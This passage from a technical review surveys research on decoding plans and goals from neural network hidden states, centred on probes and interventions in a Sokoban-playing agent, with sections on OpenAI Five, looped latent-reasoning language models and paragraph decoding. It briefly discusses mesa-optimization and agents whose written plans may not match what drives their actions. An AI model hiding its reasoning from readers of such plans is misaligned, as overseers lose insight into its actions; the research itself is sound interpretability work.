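|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations examined | GRU, 128 units | GRU, 64 units | two LSTMs | LSTM, goal module, attention module |
| Sample | 20 episodes | 100 episodes at each stage of training | 4.5 million situations for the probes | 30,000 episodes |
| Readout | t-SNE, clusters chosen by eye | UMAP, then k-means | t-SNE and linear probes | self-organizing maps |
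| Labels | experts' interpretations | position and route taken | game situations and 200 features | progress, time and properties of the goal |
| Controls | comparison with other episodes | open shortcut only; same actions for all agents | untrained agent; agent trained against itself | comparison of modules; accuracy threshold |
| Intervention | half of a larger memory set to zero in another game | none on the hidden state | none on the hidden state | goal input changed; memory reset for comparison |

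### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) applied PCA to the hidden states of recurrent navigation agents, which typically had 128 GRU units. The plots often showed a ring, and the state moved smoothly around it as the agent moved through its environment. A position on the ring might represent the agent's direction, but the researchers warn that a ring in two dimensions does not establish how the full state is organized.

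*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares a trained policy with the brain activity of fruit flies. The researchers took the first ten principal components of the policy's LSTM activations and searched all 45 pairs for one whose difference followed the agent's turning speed and whose sum followed its forward speed. As in Elman's search through pairs of components, the best pair might stand out by chance, so the researchers ran the same search on a randomly initialized policy. Even if the trained policy scores much higher, the result would be evidence about movement, not about a goal, because the labels are speeds.

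Other researchers have clustered data from outside the network. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) divides agents' movements into three types by turning angle and step size. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) applies UMAP and clustering to environment states to find phases in a simulated runner's movement. Researchers can use such clusters as labels to compare with hidden states, but the clusters can't show what the agent remembers.

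*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports an intervention on the hidden state. The researchers studied agents in mazes and in Procgen, a collection of randomly generated video games. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds a direction in the hidden states and a direction in the behaviour data that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs. The correlations were above 0.7 for all ten pairs they examined. Unlike clustering, this method is not unsupervised, because it uses the behaviour data to choose the directions.

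They then gave agents hidden states associated with good performance, which helped them explore. Randomizing only the dimensions most strongly correlated with behaviour removed this benefit, even though most of the hidden state remained intact. Those dimensions contained something the agent needed, but it could have been a goal, a memory of places already visited or a habit of movement. A partial swap between agents with different goals, as in the key-and-door test, would help distinguish these possibilities.

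## How was a plan found in an agent that plays Sokoban?

None of these maps separated a plan from a record of what the agent had just seen and done. Researchers have had more success with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. This agent's board is eight by eight squares with four boxes and four targets, and the layout changes from level to level.

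The agent sees the whole board and every move has a certain result, so unlike the DoorKey agent, it could play well without remembering anything. The rewarded outcome is always the same, so we would not expect comparing its hidden states to reveal a goal. But the agent must find a new route for every box in every level, and if it does this before it moves, its hidden state may contain those routes.

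### A hidden state laid out like the board

Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). It is "model-free" because it has no separate component for predicting how the board will change. MuZero, a better-known game-playing system, has such a component and searches through its predictions before each move. DRC agents nevertheless outperform MuZero at Sokoban, a result Bush and colleagues attribute to a 2024 paper by Chung, Niekum and Krueger on predicting agents' future actions.

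The DRC in these experiments has three convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer's cell state holds 32 numbers for every square, or 2,048 for a board of 64 squares. Each of the 32 numbers belongs to a different channel, which is a map of the board with one value per square. A layer updates each square by combining the values in the three-by-three block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

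This network runs through its three layers three times per observation, whereas an ordinary recurrent network updates its hidden state once. Each run is called a "tick". The top layer's output goes back into the bottom layer at the next tick, so nine layers of computation precede each move. A feedforward network then turns the final grid into a probability for each of the four moves.

The first evidence of planning came from behaviour. Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solve more levels when they get extra time at the start, with the opening position shown for several steps and the agent's moves not carried out. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 4.7% from six of these "thinking steps", and *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the same gain from ten. The levels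 that needed the extra time tended to have longer solutions. Extra time would help an agent that plans, but it might also help one that applies rules of thumb over several ticks.

### Probing for future moves

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent for 250 million moves and then guessed what a plan inside it would look like. What happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares next to it, so they expected the plan to consist of facts about single squares. The two facts they chose were the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

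Suppose the agent will push a box two squares to the right and then one square up, onto a target. The push direction is "right" on the box's starting square and on the next one, "up" on the square where the box turns, and "never" on the target. These labels come from a recording of the whole episode and change as the episode proceeds. After the first push, the starting square's label becomes "never", unless another box will cross it later.

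For each square, a linear probe took the 32 cell-state numbers at that square, g, and calculated a score for each value k:

l_k = w_k · g

The probe had only 160 parameters, in five sets of 32 weights. A larger version took the three-by-three block centered on the square as input and had 1,440 parameters. Bush and colleagues trained probes on each layer with 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

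Most squares have the label "never", so accuracy would be a misleading score. If the share were 80%, a probe that always answered "never" would be right 80% of the time. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. For each value, they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct, and R is the share of the true cases that the probe finds. They then averaged the five results. The probe that always answered "never" would get 0.89 for that value and 0 for the other four, so its average would be only 0.18.

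The cell-state probes did far better than similar probes trained on the raw observation. Including the neighbouring squares helped the observation probes a lot but hardly improved the cell-state probes, so the network apparently stores its information about a square's future at that square. The results were similar in all three layers.

The probes are also too small to have worked out the moves from a stored map. A linear probe that receives 32 numbers from one square cannot trace a route across the board. If it can predict which way a box will eventually leave that square, the network must already have done most of the computation needed to determine that move.

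### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues applied the probes to every square and got a board covered in arrows. The arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and early in many episodes they already showed a complete solution. Some paths had mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle. The agent's own walking route had more mistakes than the boxes' routes, so the researchers suggested that the network mainly plans the pushes and fills in the walking where necessary.

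They also decoded the arrows at successive ticks. Paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time, until they met. This resembles bidirectional search, which explores from the start and the goal at once.

In one level, the arrows at the first tick showed a box being pushed down a corridor to the nearest target. This route was impossible because the box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could not have got behind it to push it round the corner. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. The arrows also changed when the researchers added or removed walls during an episode.

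In a more systematic test, the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks, so the decoded plan more closely matched what the agent later did.

Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also includes evaluating the plans. The corridor example is consistent with evaluation, but it comes from a level they designed to make plans easy to see, and the arrows don't show why the network abandoned the first route.

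### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector to the cell state at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w_k

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. In half the levels the routes were the agent's paths to the boxes, and in the other half they were a box's paths to a target. They made 25 designs of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels per type. They added the vector for "never" on the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction until the agent or the box had moved on. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

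For comparison, they used vectors from randomly initialized probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one probe to another. When there are only two routes, a disturbance that stops the agent from taking the short one may be enough to send it down the long one. The difference in success rate between trained and random probes is therefore more informative than the trained probes' success rate alone.

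The decoded arrows are further evidence of a plan. The researchers wrote in only one arrow of the long route, but in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest and the agent followed the route. This would be hard to explain if the vectors only triggered a single move.

Bush and colleagues also tested the agent every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The better the probes could decode the plan, the more additional levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together during training.

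They report evidence of planning in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a ResNet, which is a feedforward network. For a second game, Mini PacMan, their appendix has only probing results, which they call preliminary. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Tests on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, trained their own DRC agent. In their 2024 paper, they tested interventions on ordinary hard levels instead of specially designed ones. Their probes took 192 numbers per square, consisting of the cell state and the output vector of all three layers. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they made the smallest change that would raise a probe's score to a chosen value α:

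h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's weight vector. If the score is already above α, the state doesn't change. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

The table gives each probe's F1 score and the share of cases in which editing the state had the intended effect on the agent's action. Edits often failed when the new direction would have left a box stuck, so in the last column a case is a success if any of the alternatives worked.

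| Property | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, and edits made with it were the only ones that strongly affected behaviour. The next box and the next target are the closest thing to intermediate goals in this list. Probes decoded them moderately well, but changing them rarely redirected the agent. The network may not use them as separate items, and the probes may have picked up a by-product of the planned box routes. The failed edits can't rule out that the network also stores the next target in a form these probes missed.

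When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering the network towards a worse plan, it usually produced a better one and followed it. The network evidently keeps recomputing its plan, so a single edit may not last.

### Why the agent paces

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. The 2024 paper explains this behavior as a way to gain time for planning.

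Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared cycle steps with other steps at the same point in an episode. The F1 score of the decoded plan was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the matched steps. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 elsewhere. The plan also lengthened faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

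Two interventions on the agent's behaviour support this explanation. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. So the walking itself mattered little, as long as the network had the extra time to compute.

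The researchers also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more these agents stood still instead of pacing, while the total time they spent on both stayed about the same. The researchers think a small share of the cycles are accidents.

The extra thinking time seems to prevent hasty pushes. The agent solved some levels only when it was given six thinking steps. Without those steps, it pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early.

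### Larger boards

The convolutional layers can run on a board of any size because they use the same weights at every square. Only the final feedforward network requires a board of the original size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that predict the next move at each square, and combined their predictions across the board. On medium-difficulty levels of the original size, the combined probes chose the same move as the feedforward network 77.9% of the time.

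In a collection of levels by other designers, the modified agent solved 221 of the 486 levels that were no larger than the training levels and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of a training level. On a simple zigzag course, however, it succeeded on grids up to 15 squares wide and failed on wider ones, no matter how much computing time it had.

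At this stage, the researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in the strict sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They could not find a probe for the value of a plan, and the thinking time a level required did not correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

### Channels and weights

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's 96 channels (32 in each layer) and the weights that connect them. This led them to revise their view of search. They sorted the channels as follows:

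| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| Several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the "path channels". Some represent roughly the next 10 steps, and others represent steps about 10 to 50 ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, and then the activation moves to a short-term channel. Bush and colleagues' labels could not have revealed this, because they recorded only the next push from each square.

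A path begins when the network's input weights activate squares next to a box or a target. If a box is at the left end of a row and a target is at the right, the "right" channels become active just right of the box and just left of the target. Other weights then copy the activation to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The path turns when weights pass the activation to the channel for another direction. These weights are weaker than the ones for continuing straight, so the path usually turns only when it can't go on. Walls and targets add negative activation that stops the path.

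Taufeeque and colleagues compare these weights to the transition model of a search algorithm, which specifies what each action would do. The weights encode that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, where the agent may push it right again.

When two short-term paths compete at a square, their channels inhibit each other. Suppose "down" has an activation of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5, and at each update each loses half of the other's value. After one update the activations are 0.35 and 0.20, after two they are 0.25 and 0.025, and after three "right" is below zero. The real network's updates are more complicated, but the researchers saw the same outcome in a level with two equally good routes. One route started slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes remained active.

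Bad routes disappear in a similar way. In a large level built to require backtracking, a path growing backwards from the target reached a wall. Negative activation from the wall travelled back along the path and weakened it, until an alternative at an earlier junction replaced it. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network drew a path through the wall. In a test on cases from 512 levels, the same kind of change prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. Short-term channels also receive negative activation for other reasons, such as competition between directions, which may explain the lower figure.

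This partly answers the question that the decoded arrows left open. A path's activation is a rough measure of its value. Obstacles lower the activation, and the activation determines which path survives. The network handles each box separately, and each layer has its own version of the plan. Unlike an ordinary search algorithm, the network doesn't store a separate score for each complete plan.

### What the network prefers

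Taufeeque and colleagues also tested what determines which route the network keeps. The reward favours short solutions, and the network usually finds them. They gave it a starting state with two unfinished paths, 13 and 7 squares long, each missing two squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. It seems to keep the route that connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play this tends to be the shorter one, because paths grow by one square at a time.

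They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that pursues an objective through its own internal search. The experiment gives useful evidence for this claim about how the network chooses between routes, including a harmless way its choices differ from what the reward favors. It does not locate the goal of getting boxes onto targets in the hidden state. That goal may instead lie in the weights that start a path at every target. One could test this by adding the activation for a target at an empty square and seeing whether the agent pushes a box there, though the real targets would still enter through the observation at every tick.

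### How complete is the explanation?

To find out which channels carry information over time, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of channels with those the network would have had if its memory had started from zero one step earlier. This removes older information but leaves the latest computation. The share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tried a random 37 of them, and the share fell by 41.3%.

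Changing single channels according to their labels also redirected the agent more reliably than the 2024 probes had. Success rates were 86.3% for box channels and 53.2% for agent channels, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the probes.

The choice of vector also mattered. Replacing the cell state with its average at the first tick of each step lowered performance by about 21%, whereas doing the same to the layers' output vector, h, left the agent unable to solve any level. Bush and colleagues examined only the cell state, but their probes still worked, perhaps because the two vectors look very similar, as Taufeeque and colleagues observed in their own network.

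An explanation of the weights should also let researchers repair failures. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the activation fade on large boards as paths got longer. They multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2, and the agent could then solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide. With a factor of 1.4, the activations on a 40-by-40 board became chaotic and the plan got stuck in a loop.

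Several things remain unexplained. The researchers don't know what makes the network push one box part of the way, move another, and then return to the first. Moving the agent by one square or slightly altering an obstacle can change the plan for no apparent reason. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 or 15 squares away. The 21 unlabelled channels sometimes matter, especially on difficult levels. The analysis covers only one trained network and one game.

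### Could others find the plan?

All of this work began with a good guess about what to look for. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gives some indication of how hard it is to make that guess. Du and Chung used a system called Station, in which several language models run experiments and share their results. They gave the models the Sokoban environment, a trained agent and the question of whether such agents form internal plans. The models had no internet access and did not receive the findings of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 parts for scoring.

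Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 parts, or 75.8%. The breakdown was uneven:

| Type of finding | Parts | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Interventions | 3 | 60.5% |

The models did not find that the agent plans from both ends. Two other automated research systems recovered only 6% to 19% of the parts. Du and Chung attribute this largely to the systems choosing unsuitable probing targets early on, which hindered their later analyses.

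Station's success is only partly independent confirmation. Bush and colleagues' paper appeared in April 2025, before the training cutoff of some of the models, so it may have been in their training data. Stephen Chung is also an author of both papers, although the scoring was automated and agreed with an expert's blind judgment in 64 of 66 cases. The scoring rewarded resemblance to the original work, including details such as interventions on levels with a short and a long route, so a different but equally sound demonstration could have lost points.

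### What clustering would probably have missed

Researchers can use clustering without guessing what to look for, but they probably would not have found this plan by clustering whole hidden states. This is an inference from how the network stores the plan, not an experimental result.

The plan is spread over many squares and channels, and each level requires a different plan. Suppose a single channel marks a route to the right with a 1 on six squares in a row and has 0 everywhere else. On another board, the same route runs one row lower. The two maps have no active squares in common, so the distance between them is √12, or about 3.5. Either map is only √6, or about 2.4, from a map with no plan. A cluster tree would therefore merge one of the routes with the empty map before it merged the two routes with each other.

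Comparing states from a single level would avoid this problem, but a change of plan might still have little effect on the distance between states. If a new route for one box changes three channels on five squares, only 15 of a layer's 2,048 numbers change. The positions of the boxes and the agent could easily affect the distance more. The main clusters would then reflect the level or the agent's progress through it, and a UMAP or t-SNE map based on the same distances would have the same weakness.

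The local probes avoided both problems. They used the same weights on every square of every level, so a push to the right was treated the same way wherever it occurred, and training reduced the influence of numbers that didn't help predict it. The researchers could also label every square automatically by replaying the episode, which would be harder in a game where nobody knows what the parts of a plan are.

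Clustering might work better on single squares than on whole states. A researcher could collect the 32 numbers for each square across thousands of boards and group these vectors. Squares that a box will leave to the right might then form a group without any labels. However, the same numbers also describe the agent's path and nearby objects, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels are offset from the board by a few squares, so one vector can mix facts about several places. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which need no labels either, and report that these did not work well on this network. Even if the groups matched directions, each would contain only one step of a route, and the researcher would have to map the groups back onto the board to see where the box was going.

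## Do these methods work on larger hidden states?

Suppose an agent's hidden state stores 100 independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One feature records whether the agent's goal is the key or the door, and the other 99 record things such as the agent's position and what it has in view.

The squared distance between two states is then the number of features in which they differ. Two states with the same goal differ in an average of 49.5 features, half of the other 99. Two states with different goals also differ in the goal itself, so their average is 50.5. The distance varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 5, which easily hides the goal's contribution of 1. If we drew one pair with the same goal and one pair with different goals, the same-goal pair would be closer only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

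Even the most similar states often have different goals. Two states that differ in d of the 100 features share any particular feature with probability 1 − d/100. In a sample of 1,000 states, a state typically differs from its nearest neighbour in about 34 features, so the two have the same goal only 66% of the time. Grouping the states by goal gives a silhouette score of about 0.01. PCA does no better, because all the features have the same variance and the goal accounts for only 1% of the total variance.

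A linear probe can read the goal exactly, using a weight of 1 on the goal feature, a weight of 0 on the others and a threshold of one half. It would work just as well if the network rotated the state so that no single unit held the goal, since the weights can rotate too. The probe can do this because it is trained on labels, which determine which of the many possible directions it uses.

Without labels, we could detect the goal only if it were much larger than the other features, as it was when we rescaled the toy agent's goal number. If the goal were 0 or 5 instead of 0 or 1, it would add 25 to the squared distance between states with different goals, five times the standard deviation.

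Clustering would also find the goal if many other features changed with it. If 30 of the other features always matched the goal, the average squared distance would be 34.5 between states with the same goal and 65.5 between states with different goals, with a standard deviation of about 4. But the clusters could then just as well reflect those 30 features. Matched pairs like those in the key-and-door test would avoid both problems, but in a large hidden state it is hard to know which features have to match.

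### More features than units

In this example, each feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, so 100 features need 100 units. A network can represent more features than it has units by using directions that are only roughly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition.

For example, a state with two numbers can hold three features, A, B and C, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only A is active, measuring the state along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network ignores negative values, it reads the state correctly. When A and B are both active, the measurements along their directions are both 0.5, so the network can still detect both. But when all three are active, they cancel out, leaving the same state as when none is active. Superposition works only if few features are active at once.

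Larger hidden states have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers for each word or word fragment, which gives a typical dot product of about 0.02.

Clustering suits such states badly because it puts each state in a single group, while a state may have many features at once. A hundred yes-or-no features can occur in about 10^30 combinations, far too many for one cluster each, but a list of 100 directions describes them all. Sparse feature methods try to find such a list without labels. A sparse autoencoder, for example, computes

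f = ReLU(A h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

where h is the original state, f is a long list of feature strengths, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The training adjusts A, D, b and c to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate, and the second keeps most feature strengths at zero. The columns of D have a fixed length because the network could otherwise reduce the second term by making f smaller and D larger. A state can then have separate features for "facing a wall", "carrying the key" and "heading for the door", if the method finds them.

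A person still has to name the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and the autoencoder may split one feature into several or miss it. Sparse autoencoders also assume that few features are active at once, which is false for our 100-feature state, where about half are active at any time. They worked poorly on the Sokoban network too.

### Predicting objectives in Dota 2

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. Games last about 40 minutes on average. A separate LSTM controlled each character on its team. In 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days, and the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

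Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, used the LSTM's hidden state to predict events such as a character reaching part of the map or destroying a tower. Their decoders were neural networks with several layers. The label for each event rose towards 1 as the event approached:

y_t = max(γ y_(t+1), x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens at the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. A step lasted about 0.13 seconds, so the label was about 0.61 one minute before the event and 0.78 half a minute before. The training data came in 34-second slices. If an event had not happened by the end of a slice, the researchers filled in the missing label with the decoder's prediction at that point.

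The researchers tested the decoders on 1,000 games the system played against itself, and report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They plot the F1 score and recall over training but do not state the values. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best around version 10,000 of the agent, while predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until the last version, 56,000.

They also ran the decoders on two games that OpenAI Five played against OG, the world champions. In the first, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy character came to defend the tower.

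The results for enemy objectives are a reason for caution. The agent does not decide which of its buildings the enemy will attack, so the decoders must have predicted those attacks from information about the game state. They could have predicted the team's own attacks in the same way, for instance from the characters' positions and strength. A decoder with several layers can make some of these inferences itself, and Raiman and colleagues do not compare their decoders with one trained on the raw observations.

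The horizon is also hard to interpret on its own. It is based on the earliest moment when a decoder correctly predicted each event, so a decoder that constantly predicted the fall of the same tower would seem to have a long horizon. The F1 score penalizes such false alarms, but readers would need its value at each horizon to judge the 90-second claim.

Raiman and colleagues did not test whether the agent used the decoded information. For example, they could have changed the hidden state so that the decoder predicted an attack on a different tower, then watched where the team went.

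### Language models with a recurrent state

Many language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Some researchers have instead trained models to repeat part of their computation on hidden vectors before producing the next word, which gives the models a recurrent hidden state.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Its first layers turn the text into vectors e, one for each token (a word or word fragment). A block of four layers, R, then updates a state s over and over:

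s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

The state has 5,280 numbers per token and starts from random values. After the last repetition, the final layers turn the state into probabilities for the next token. With 32 repetitions, the average in training, the model's eight layers do as much computation as 132 ordinary layers.

Unlike an agent's hidden state, this state does not normally carry over from one time step to the next. It develops while the model processes one token, then restarts from new random values for the next. The model can still use its earlier computations, because attention gives it access to the vectors of previous tokens.

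Geiping and colleagues applied PCA to the states of all tokens in a text and plotted the paths of individual tokens along the first six components. Many paths ended at a fixed point. Others looped, such as the path for "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. A third kind, which the researchers call "sliders", drifted steadily in one direction, and the model might use these to count repetitions. The state took longer to settle for tokens in important parts of a question. The same token produced similar paths from different random starting values.

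These plots show how the state moves but not what it represents. Geiping and colleagues suggest that a loop could be part of a calculation, since networks trained on arithmetic sometimes use periodic patterns. But they also found loops for words such as "makes" and "thinks", and the plots cover only selected tokens. To link a loop to a plan, a researcher could compare problems that contain the same numbers but require different steps, then change the loop and see whether the answer changes.

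*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate steps in the same model. If the model solves (2 + 3) × 4 in two steps, we might expect 5 to become prominent in its state before 20 does. The researchers tested this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output weights to an unfinished state to see which tokens it makes most likely, and the coda lens, which uses the model's final layers instead. They found little evidence of readable intermediate steps, and the results depended heavily on the layer and lens used. More repetitions improved the model's answers only slightly, and it still performed much worse than models that write out their reasoning. The model may still compute intermediate results in a form that neither lens can read.

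### Continuous thoughts

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) adds a recurrent loop to GPT-2, an older language model. Normally, the model turns its last hidden vector into a word and receives that word as its next input. With the paper's method, Coconut, it receives the vector itself, called a continuous thought. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes this as h_k = f(h_(k−1)), the same form as a recurrent network without new input, although the model can also access the question through attention.

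The researchers first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. In one test, ProsQA, the model had to find a path through a network of made-up categories. In one example, four categories were possible first steps. To see what a continuous thought contained, the researchers made the model continue in words after it and recorded the probability of each category.

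After one thought, "lempus" was the most likely category, with a probability of 0.33. After two, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, although the path to it led through "grimpus" rather than "lempus". Across the test set, the probability was spread over several options after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, which explores several paths at once before choosing one.

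The evidence here comes from the model's forced answers, not from a map of its hidden states. These answers show that the model had not committed to "lempus" after the first thought, but it could be uncertain among four options without exploring what follows from each. A better test would remove "grimpus" from the first thought and check whether "rorpus" became less likely after the second.

Comparisons with other versions of the model also weaken the claim that it needed continuous thoughts to search. The table shows accuracy on ProsQA and on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems.

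| Version | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained on answers only | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Same training stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Same training stages, pause tokens in place of the removed steps | 96.6% | 24.1% |

On ProsQA, gradually removing the written steps accounts for almost all of the improvement, whether or not the model uses continuous thoughts. Continuous thoughts did help with the maths problems, where the first thought often decoded to an intermediate result.

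*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes studies in which researchers match hidden states to written reasoning steps, then remove, steer or transplant the states to test the match.

It is unclear whether any deployed frontier agent uses recurrent hidden reasoning. Geiping and colleagues call their model a proof of concept, and Hao and colleagues used GPT-2. Repetition also has practical drawbacks, since each additional loop makes the model slower and, in standard implementations, increases the memory required (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). But developers do not always publish how their models work, so the published research cannot rule out that a deployed agent reasons this way.

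### Where an ordinary transformer keeps its memory

Instead of carrying one hidden state forward, an ordinary transformer computes a vector for every token at every layer. If h_l is a token's vector at layer l, then

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

where a_l is information that attention brings from this and earlier tokens, and m_l is the output of a small feedforward network. Researchers call the sequence of vectors h_l the residual stream. In Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, it has 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, or about 333,000 numbers for each token.

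An agent built on such a model adds its actions and their results to a growing text, and the model processes the whole text at each turn (Cui and Luo, 2026, *Do Agents Think Deeper?*). If the text begins with the user's instruction to "take the key to the box", the model can look back at it whenever it chooses an action. The latest vector might therefore contain no trace of the goal until the agent needs it. The agent may also have written its plan in the text, where anyone can read it, but the written plan may not match what determines the agent's actions.

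Cui and Luo also found that the important layers can change during a task. They skipped individual layers of a Qwen3 model in a coding task and measured the effect on its later predictions. Skipping middle and deeper layers had little effect in the first turn but much more by the fourth. They did not examine what these layers represented, but a researcher who looked for a goal in only one layer could miss it in some turns.

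### Decoding the next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode what a language model was about to write. They took the residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B, Meta's three-billion-parameter model, at the blank line between two paragraphs.

In one method, they copied these vectors into a fresh copy of the model that had no other text, and let it write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the vectors to a 1,024-number summary of the next paragraph, which a separate model turned back into text. They then measured how similar the decoded text was to the paragraph the model had actually written:

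| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Model with no information | 0.20 |
| Copied vectors | 0.43 |
| Model shown the first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Model shown all the preceding text | 0.82 |

The linear map identified the subject more often than copied vectors did, but recovered details less often. Its text was at least in a related field 76% of the time, compared with 43% for copied vectors. But only 3% of its texts shared moderately detailed content with the real paragraph, compared with 15% for copied vectors and 79% for the model that saw all the preceding text. Attempts to decode an outline of a whole document from the vectors at its start recovered little beyond the general subject.

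Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about upcoming text, and they leave open whether the model uses it. This definition is easy to satisfy because the prompts mentioned topics to cover, so the vectors may have contained a record of the instructions rather than a plan. Copying the vectors also uses the entire language model to decode them. If the model received only the topic "Mayan architecture", it could write a suitable paragraph without recovering a plan.

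They also tested when information about the next topic appears, using Gemma 2 9B and texts that switched topics. The decoded text's average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 just before the blank line between the topics, 0.48 at the blank line, and 0.65 after it. The activations apparently contained information mainly about the current paragraph, and about the next topic only once the model reached it.

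### Rhymes that are decodable but unused

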